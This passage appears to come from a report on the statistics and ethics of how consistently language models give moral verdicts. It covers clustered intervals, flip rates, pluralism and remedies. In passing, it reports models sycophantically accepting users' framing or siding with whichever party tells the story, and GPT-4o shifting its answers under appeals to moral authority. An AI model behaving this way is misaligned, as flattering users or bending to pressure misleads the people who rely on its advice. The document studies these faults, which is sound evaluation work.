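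When every scenario has the same number of comparisons, the formula is almost exactly the standard deviation of the scenarios' flip rates divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. The earlier histogram gave all of Model A's contested scenarios the same underlying flip rate. Real scenarios will differ, particularly when the model can choose among four answers, so suppose that their flip rates have a standard deviation of 35 points. The interval is then

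±1.96 × 35 / √150 = ±5.6 points,

or 39% to 51%. Adding two comparisons per scenario, for 1,800 in total, would shrink the false interval to ±2.3 points but the correct one by less than 0.1.

For a claim about only these 150 scenarios, the relevant variation is between comparisons on the same scenario, and the interval is about ±1.9 points. An interval of ±2.5 points is therefore too wide for that claim and much too narrow for the general one.

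The difference can also be large in real data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a Python library that can do this analysis. It takes a table with one row per result, in which the evaluator would enter the scenario as the item and 1 or 0 as the score. Its function for clustered data uses a bootstrap, which draws 150 scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons for each, recalculates the flip rate and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results gives the interval. The library's Wilson and exact intervals assume independent scores, so nobody should apply them to the 1,500 rows. (The paper attributes Miller's threefold gap to repeated answers to the same question, but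 it comes from different questions about the same passage.)

Scenarios can also be related to one another. The 680 high-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice were developed from 100 handwritten ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 school maths problems generated from templates. The average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

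The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of scenarios per source and *ρ* is the correlation between scenarios from the same source. If Model A's 150 contested scenarios came from 15 templates with ten scenarios each, and *ρ* were 0.3, the variance would be 3.7 times as large and the interval would widen from ±5.6 to ±10.8 points.

Resampling whole templates is the natural way to calculate such an interval, but it needs more than a handful of templates. With ten, Qiu's bootstrap intervals contained the right value only 85% of the time. Simple intervals widened by a correlation estimated from other questions contained it 93% to 98% of the time.

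### More runs cannot replace more scenarios

More comparisons per scenario reduce only part of the uncertainty. For Model A, the variance of the scenarios' flip rates is 0.35², or 0.1225. About 0.109 of this reflects real differences between scenarios, and the rest is noise, which equals 0.139 divided by the number of comparisons per scenario. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals in percentage points.

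| Comparisons per scenario | 20 scenarios | 150 scenarios | 600 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±23 | ±8.0 | ±4.0 |
| 2 | ±20 | ±6.8 | ±3.4 |
| 10 | ±16 | ±5.6 | ±2.8 |
| 100 | ±16 | ±5.3 | ±2.7 |
| Unlimited | ±15 | ±5.3 | ±2.6 |

(With 20 scenarios, the multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96, because so few give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.)

An evaluator with 150 scenarios can't reach ±5 points at any number of runs. With ten comparisons per scenario, the number of scenarios needed is

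(1.96 × 35 / 5)² = 188.2, or 189 after rounding up.

If 15% of the available scenarios are contested, an evaluator sampling at random would have to screen about 1,260 to find 189 contested ones, although a panel of models can reduce that number. Spreading the same 1,500 comparisons over 750 contested scenarios, two for each, would give ±3.0 points. But 600 extra scenarios would need 12,000 human ratings at 20 per scenario, so the cheapest design depends on whether ratings or model calls cost more.

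The standard deviation in this formula has to come from a pilot or earlier models. Earlier models can be a good guide. Qiu used results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, to predict how much the score's standard deviation would change if the tasks came from fewer repositories. For a typical new system, the prediction was within 3% in three of the four designs tested, though individual systems varied more.

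Lowering the temperature is a poor way to narrow an interval. Miller gives the example of a true–false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples. The same can happen with flips, because a scenario that flips in 60% of comparisons at an ordinary temperature may flip in all of them at zero.

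### An interval for the excess flip rate

Model A's excess flip rate on contested scenarios is 7 points (45% minus a repeat baseline of 38%). To get its interval, the evaluator subtracts each scenario's repeat baseline from its flip rate and treats the 150 differences as the data. If they have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval is

±1.96 × 30 / √150 = ±4.8 points,

or 2.2 to 11.8. The flip rate and the baseline may share runs of the original prompt, because each scenario contributes only one difference.

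Using differences narrows the interval because scenarios with high baselines also tend to have high flip rates. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions. If the baselines have a standard deviation of 25 points and the evaluator ignores the pairing, the interval widens to ±6.9 points and only just excludes zero.

The same steps work for the excess over the average of both prompts' baselines.

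Before running the test, the evaluator can calculate how many scenarios it would take to detect an excess of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting an excess of *δ* points at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula becomes

number of scenarios = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / *δ*².

An excess of 7 points requires about 145 scenarios, so Model A's 150 are barely enough. An excess of 3 points requires about 785.

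An evaluator who reports five kinds of variation in two groups has ten intervals to examine. Even if no variation had any effect and the results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero. The library *evalci* includes Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold according to the number of tests. Alternatively, the evaluator can name one main comparison in advance and label the others exploratory.

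### Small groups

With 20 contested scenarios, Model A's interval runs from about 29% to 61%, which is wide but usable. The usual formula becomes unreliable when groups are this small and rates are near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap also performed poorly.

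If each of 20 settled scenarios is compared once and none flips, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson method gives 0% to 16%. The Wilson and exact (Clopper–Pearson) methods both suit small groups with one comparison per scenario. For 9 flips in 20 scenarios, Wilson gives 26% to 66% and the exact method gives 23% to 68%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary.

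Neither method applies directly to repeated comparisons. If 20 scenarios had ten comparisons each and no flips, treating the 200 results as independent would give an upper limit of 1.9%, which is far too low. A safe alternative is to count scenarios. None of the 20 flipped in ten comparisons, so probably fewer than 16% of such scenarios would flip at least once in ten comparisons.

For repeated comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate and estimates how much those rates vary around the overall rate. In their simulations of clustered questions, it was the only method with the right coverage at every size. This is partly because they drew the true values from the distributions that the model assumes. When they changed those distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

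Evaluators can also borrow information from other groups. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend hierarchical models for this. Such models pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, and they pull small groups hardest. This *partial pooling* gives more stable estimates when a group has fewer than about 20 data points. In its simplest form,

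pooled estimate = *w* × group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average of all groups,

where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + SE²), *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own rate.

For contested scenarios, pooling can remove the difference the evaluator is looking for. Suppose a test has one contested group among many settled ones, an average flip rate of 10%, and a *τ* of 10 points. With 20 contested scenarios, the standard error is 7.8 points and *w* is 0.62, so pooling lowers the contested group's estimated flip rate from 45% to 32%. With 150 scenarios, pooling lowers it only to 42%.

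Pooling is safer when the groups it combines are similar. An evaluator with a dozen contested scenarios on each of several topics, such as family, money and end-of-life care, can pool the contested topics and model the settled ones separately. The evaluator should report the unpooled rates next to the pooled ones so readers can see how much pooling changed them.

### A filled-in table

The table below reports the invented test of Model A, with 95% intervals in brackets.

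| Group | Scenarios | Repeat baseline | Flip rate | Excess flip rate, in points | Worst tail | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 850 | 2% | 3% (2.3 to 3.7) | 1 (0.5 to 1.5) | 21% | 2% |
| Contested | 150 | 38% | 45% (39 to 51) | 7 (2.2 to 11.8) | 89% | 18% |
| All (85% settled, 15% contested) | 1,000 | 7.4% | 9.3% (8.3 to 10.3) | 1.9 (1.0 to 2.8) | 63% | 4.4% |

The worst tail is the flip rate among the most unstable tenth of a group's scenarios. The evaluator uses half of the comparisons to pick those scenarios and the other half to measure their flip rate. Abstentions are answers of "either verdict is defensible" or "I need a specific missing fact". For the settled group, the intervals assume standard deviations of 10 points for the flip rates and 8 points for the differences. The worst-tail figures assume that the scenarios' flip rates follow a beta distribution,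 a common choice for proportions.

Readers also need some notes to interpret the figures. For Model A, they might look like this:

- Grouping rule: 20 adult raters from the country where the service operates judged each scenario. Settled means that at least 18 agreed, and contested means that at most 15 did. The evaluator saved the labels before the first run.
- Model version: the provider's full version name and the dates of the first and last runs.
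- Settings: temperature 1, instructions in the user's message, four answer options in random order and the verdict before the explanation.
- Variations: ten rewordings of each scenario, with fresh runs of both prompts for every comparison.
- Exclusions: 103 scenarios on which 16 or 17 raters agreed, reported separately. Reviewers also rejected 61 rewordings (38 settled, 23 contested), and the evaluator replaced them. The model refused no prompts.
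- Intervals: clustered by scenario, with group sizes held fixed.

The evaluator should also publish the prompts and a file with one row per run, so that other researchers can recalculate the figures.

These results support three claims about Model A:

- On contested scenarios like those in the test, a reworded question gets a different verdict about 45% of the time.
- Verdicts change much more often on contested scenarios than on settled ones. The gap is 42 points, with an interval of about ±5.6.
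- On contested scenarios, rewording a question changes the verdict more often than repeating it does.

Three other claims would go too far:

- *"Users who reword a question will get a different verdict 9.3% of the time."* This holds only if 15% of their questions are contested and the questions otherwise resemble the test's.
- *"Rewording adds seven times as many flips on contested scenarios as on settled ones."* The best estimates are 7 points and 1 point, but with intervals this wide, the true ratio could plausibly be 3 or 16.
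- *"Wording has little effect on contested verdicts, because most flips also happen on repetition."* A small excess can hide a considerable shift in the model's leaning, and the table doesn't include the reworded prompts' own baseline.

### What developers and benchmarks publish

Published accuracy results usually contain much less detail. Messing checked which sources of variation six widely used benchmarks account for. MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI accounted for none of them. AILuminate, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena accounted for the choice of items but did not measure the effect of prompt wording or temperature.

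Miller singles out Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 as a notable exception among developers because it gave confidence intervals for a number of benchmarks. The report still falls well short of the table above. Meta calculated every interval with the formula for independent right-or-wrong answers, and Miller thinks the intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow because many questions share a passage.

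Chandrahas later reanalysed the report's comparison of nine models on MMLU, using each model's overall accuracy because the individual answers were not public. The report didn't disclose whether Meta had tested every competitor itself or copied some developers' own figures. The reanalysis corrected for all 36 pairings and found that three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant. A developer who reported Model A in the same way would publish 9.3% with an interval of about one point either side, and no group rates.

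Official guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. A best-practice document on automated evaluations from an international network, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results.

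Readers can compare a consistency score in a developer's system card (the document that describes a new model's tests) with the table column by column. The share of contested scenarios and the repeat baseline are the most important items to look for.

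## What instability in a contested case does and does not show

If a system card reported a flip rate of 45% on contested scenarios, readers would disagree about how bad that is. Some would call it a fault, as nearly everyone would on settled scenarios. Others would see it as a fair reflection of how people disagree, and others would worry more about a model that never changes its verdict.

### Opposite advice for the same case

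Suppose two nurses in identical situations ask the same advice service whether to report a friend who came to work hungover. The service tells one to report the friend and the other to keep quiet, either because they worded the question differently or because of random sampling in the model. Either answer may be defensible, but nothing about the nurses' situations justifies giving them different ones.

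Researchers have worked out this objection mostly for predictive models. Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, a situation called *predictive multiplicity*. In content moderation, models that differ only in the random seed used in training can disagree about whether a post is toxic, and *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) treats this as a threat to free expression and procedural fairness. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which draws on 1,500 trained models, warns that conflicting medical predictions can erode trust and lead to inconsistent treatment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that a decision is hard to justify on its merits if it depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution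 happens to use.

The comparison with moral verdicts is imperfect. Researchers can check that two medical models are equally accurate because a patient eventually falls ill or stays well, but no later event settles who was right in a contested scenario. The objection still applies to moral verdicts because it concerns treating similar cases the same way.

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that arbitrariness is usually a moral problem in itself. They argue that it becomes one in special circumstances, such as when many institutions use the same algorithm and it arbitrarily excludes the same person each time. Suppose ten employers each use a separate model that rejects a borderline applicant half the time at random. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If they all use one perfectly stable model and it happens to reject her, all ten reject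 her. On this view, a lower flip rate can make an arbitrary system more harmful.

Flips caused by wording are also a concern because people from different backgrounds write differently. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examined decisions on complaints that two models had rewritten in the voices of different personas. The researchers also repeated the scoring, used all six orders of the answer options and collected separate paraphrases for the same persona. In one of the systems tested, persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation among versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, the option order and random noise. An audit with only one answer per persona could easily have mistaken that variation for discrimination. Even a small persona effect matters, though, because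 unlike noise, it can disadvantage the same people every time.

Nokhiz and colleagues, whose study tested coherence within one school of moral philosophy, go further and argue that if a model can't hold to its own principles in closely related cases, aligning it with human values becomes "a moving target". Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The headline contradiction rate of 78% is based on 7 of 9 pairs of replies. All nine pairs are about one scenario (telling a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store) and come from prompts that appeal to duty. The fractions in their tables imply 19 contradictions across all 108 pairs, or 18%, and 24 of the 36 combinations of model, scenario and school had none.

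The prompts also changed more than the framing. One asked whether lying to the mother was morally correct, and another asked whether telling her the truth was. In the published example, Llama answered both by saying that a lie could be compassionate and that the right choice depended on the circumstances. The researchers found a mismatch because one reply based moral correctness on motives and consequences, while the other based it on an obligation to weigh them. Most readers would say the two replies agreed. Because the study didn't repeat identical prompts, it also can't separate the effect of wording from the ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt.

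### Varied answers where people are divided

If people disagree, it is not obvious that a model should always take the same side. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that common training methods fit models to an average preference and so treat human variation as noise. They call an answer *correct* if somebody can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A contested scenario has more than one reasonable answer, and they describe three ways in which a model could respect that:

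- *Overton pluralism*: one response presents all the reasonable answers.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religious tradition.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Only distributional pluralism treats variation between runs as a merit. Suppose a woman skipped her brother's wedding because their estranged father was coming, and 60% of a population would say she was wrong. Two people chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time, so a model that matched this population would have a repeat baseline of 48%, and a baseline of zero would be a fault. Rewording the question should still leave the model's split at 60–40, unless the new wording would also change people's answers.

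This standard suits a model that simulates a population or helps pilot a survey, but it is a poor fit for advice. Someone who asks once gets one answer and can't tell that many others with the same question were told the opposite. Only an evaluator who compares many runs can see that the answers vary. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model's behavior. They add that a model that reproduces opinions in proportion to their prevalence will also reproduce common harmful ones.

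Disagreement among reasonable people is therefore a better reason to present both views in one answer than to alternate between them. A model that always presented both would have a flip rate of zero if the test accepted "either verdict is defensible" as an answer. Chat models may already do this to some extent, since their longer replies typically include a few perspectives, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). One earlier system used several community-specific models and a separate model to merge their views, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several views directly.

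The main danger is false balance, in which a poorly supported view appears equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, but Sorensen and colleagues note that current models struggle to do this.

Steerable pluralism affects what counts as a flip. If a user asks what her church would say about the wedding, the model's verdict may properly change because she has asked a different question. The evaluator should leave that comparison out of the flip rate.

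### Steady answers to open questions

A model that always takes the same side of an open question gets a perfect consistency score but gives its users no hint that many sensible people would disagree.

The best evidence that this happens comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), in which Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a kidney and compared the answers with people's answers in earlier studies. In one experiment, each model judged the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times at a temperature of 1. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their responses. For the eight models in the published table, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

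Those figures must measure departures from each model's own usual choice, not from the human majority. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 6.2%, preferred patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people. Going against the human majority every time on just one of the 14 pairs would have produced a score of at least 7.1%. The figures also imply repeat baselines of at most about 0.5% to 12%, so these models would have scored highly on a consistency test.

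In another experiment, the researchers used the controversial pairs of patients from the earlier study of how often people change their own choices about who should get a kidney. On several pairs, most models systematically favored the patient whom most people did not. The complaint is that the models did this so consistently and with no sign of doubt, since taking the minority side of an open question is not an error in itself.

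The lack of a neutral option does not explain this. When models could answer "flip a coin", they rarely did. Replacing that option with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. By contrast, in the study of forced choice described earlier, models often declined to rank two abstract values. So a model that says "it depends" about fairness and privacy may still choose firmly between two patients.

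It is less clear how often a model *should* hesitate. That depends partly on whether the model is supposed to resemble a single person or a population, since a single person varies less. Dickerson and colleagues choose the population because one deployed system answers everybody's questions. But their human participants used the coin at similar rates in most scenarios, so how often people used it is a poor guide to which scenarios were contested. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, the university's news article on the study, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. If so, a model that rarely flips a coin isn't necessarily overlooking a hard question.

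Training can also make a model more decisive without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, arguing from an assigned ethical framework. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. The table shows what changed on tests the model had not trained on.

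| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed, high-ambiguity scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, reordering flipped the model's answers less than half as often. But both parties to a quarrel could still often consult the model and each be told they were right. The improvement also did not extend to other kinds of reordering. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

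The study shows that a large improvement in a flip rate can leave other faults in place. Two variants of the training method also reduced order flips without reducing sycophancy. But the study covers only one small model and one run of each method, so it doesn't show that training for consistency generally harms judgment.

A well-argued explanation doesn't show whether a verdict is firm either. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The top two stages, which appeal to social contracts or universal principles, accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% in people. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas.

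These results describe the style of a model's reasons, so they don't show whether its verdicts are stable. A model could invoke human dignity to justify sacrificing one person on one run and to forbid it on the next. Kasat and colleagues also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for lower-stage choices. That finding is harder to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at any stage can defend either choice in most of these dilemmas.

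### Two questions to ask about a result

Much of the dispute becomes clearer once the evaluator knows whether the verdict varies when the prompt is exactly the same, and whether the distribution of verdicts moves when only the wording changes. The repeat baseline measures the first. To measure the second, the evaluator needs the excess over the average of both prompts' baselines, or the total variation distance corrected for chance.

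The table gives four invented results for the wedding scenario, in which one prompt says the woman "skipped" the wedding and the other says she "stayed away".

| Varies on repeats? | Moves with wording? | "She was wrong", first prompt | "She was wrong", second prompt | Average repeat baseline | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
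| No | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% | 40% | 45% | 54% |

A model that varies in neither way gives everyone who asks the same advice about the same case. Someone worried about false decisiveness would still object that it always blames the woman when 40% of people would not. That objection would not apply if the model always answered that either verdict is defensible. The flip rate is zero in both cases, so readers also need to know how human judgments split and how often the model abstains.

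If a model's verdict varies only when the same prompt is repeated, chance determines which verdict each user gets. Anyone who wants like cases treated alike will object. A defender of distributional pluralism can reply that a 60–40 split, for example, is the right one, but must then name a population and show that its views divide that way. Each answer may still sound certain, so the worry about false decisiveness remains.

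A model whose verdict depends only on wording is the hardest to defend. It gives one verdict every time to people who write "skipped" and the opposite verdict every time to people who write "stayed away", which doesn't reflect disagreement in any population. It also looks perfectly consistent in a test that only repeats prompts. GPT-4.1 came close to this pattern in the Reddit study, where it was nearly unanimous on repeats but changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved. The best defence is that the new wording or placement carried relevant information, and the evaluator can check whether it did.

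When a model's verdict varies in both ways, both complaints apply, and the split of opinion in a population can justify at most one of the two distributions. Llama 3.3's verdicts varied in both ways on the data-policy scenario described earlier, though mostly across repetitions.

A flip rate alone can't distinguish ordinary variation from sensitivity to order. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report rates of 14.3% and 6.6% from runs at a temperature of 0.7, so training may have reduced either or both.

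### What depends on the use

Someone who asks for private advice usually wants help with a decision. On a contested question, an answer that explains both views and what would favor each is often more useful than a verdict. Small changes in emphasis from run to run do little harm, but opposite verdicts matter more. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on moral dilemmas shifted users' own judgments, and the users underestimated its influence. If a user asks for a verdict from within her own tradition, the model should follow that tradition consistently.

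In content moderation, the platform has already chosen a rule. Users may reasonably disagree with it, but their disagreement doesn't justify removing one person's joke and leaving up an identical one. If a model gives different verdicts on the same post, enforcement depends on chance, and if its verdicts change with wording, people who learn the right phrases can avoid enforcement. Perfect stability can also do harm. Creel and Hellman warn that if many platforms use the same classifier, an arbitrary decision against a post will be repeated against its author on all of them.

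Grading by a model is similar. Two teachers may reasonably value originality and accuracy differently, but students with identical essays should get the same mark under one teacher's rubric. An unluckily high mark for one student does not help another who got an unluckily low one. Instability matters less in a benchmark's overall score because such errors can cancel out, unless they favor one model's style.

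The strongest case for deliberate variation concerns scarce goods. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) uses the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a lottery respects the claims of people who don't receive the good by giving each of them a chance. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a model that always picks the same one gives the other no chance. The paper adds that always choosing the same candidates stops decision-makers from learning how others would have done.

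Random sampling from a language model is still a poor way to run a lottery. In a fair lottery, the organizers establish who has a claim, set the odds openly and draw once. A model's odds are a by-product of its training and sampling temperature, and an official who dislikes the result can run the prompt again. An institution that wants a lottery should draw lots separately and use the model, if at all, only to help judge who has a claim. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems for ethically sensitive decisions show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies, and that institutions record and review abstentions.

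### What each remedy risks

Lowering the temperature is the easiest way to stop variation on repeats, but it doesn't resolve the underlying split between verdicts. At temperature zero, the model with a 60–40 split on both prompts would blame the woman every time, and its users could no longer tell that the question was close. The model with splits of 70–30 and 40–60 would blame her every time under the first wording and never under the second, so its flip rate would rise from 54% to 100%. An evaluator should therefore test for sensitivity to wording again after lowering the temperature or switching to majority verdicts.

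Combining several models and abstaining when they disagree preserves some information about which cases are close. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* finds that this reduces conflicting medical predictions and improves accuracy. For contested moral questions, abstaining leaves the hardest decisions to people, so the institution needs staff to make them. The method also fails when the models share a bias and agree on a question that divides people.

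If a model's verdict changes with the wording, a developer can train it to give the same verdict across paraphrases. But the model may also learn to ignore details that should matter. The variation in the minimal set that adds a new fact can reveal this. Rewriting every user's story in a standard form before the model judges it can also lose such details. If the instability comes from two conflicting rules in the developer's document, the developer can settle the conflict there, but that decides the contested question for every user.

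Asking the model to reason for longer does not reliably make its answers more stable. In a subset of trials by Kim and Flanigan, notes that appealed to moral authority led GPT-4o away from the benchmark's answer 10.0% of the time when it answered at once, 32.1% when it first reasoned in one or two sentences, and 56.0% when it could reason at any length. More reasoning may have given the model more chances to justify the suggested answer.

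A falsely decisive model can be trained to express indecision, but it is hard to make it do so in the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, who could also choose the coin flip. After training, all four models expressed indecision, which none had done before. But in more than 60% of the cases where the models were indecisive, the person had been decisive, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin flip. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person, and people shown similar patients may differ in whether they hesitate.

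Examples in the prompt can have the same side effect. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained Gemma model four worked examples chosen for the task, flips under reordering fell to 2.1%, and siding with the narrator fell from 45.3% to 26.8%. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%, and declared 32 of 587 low-ambiguity scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.
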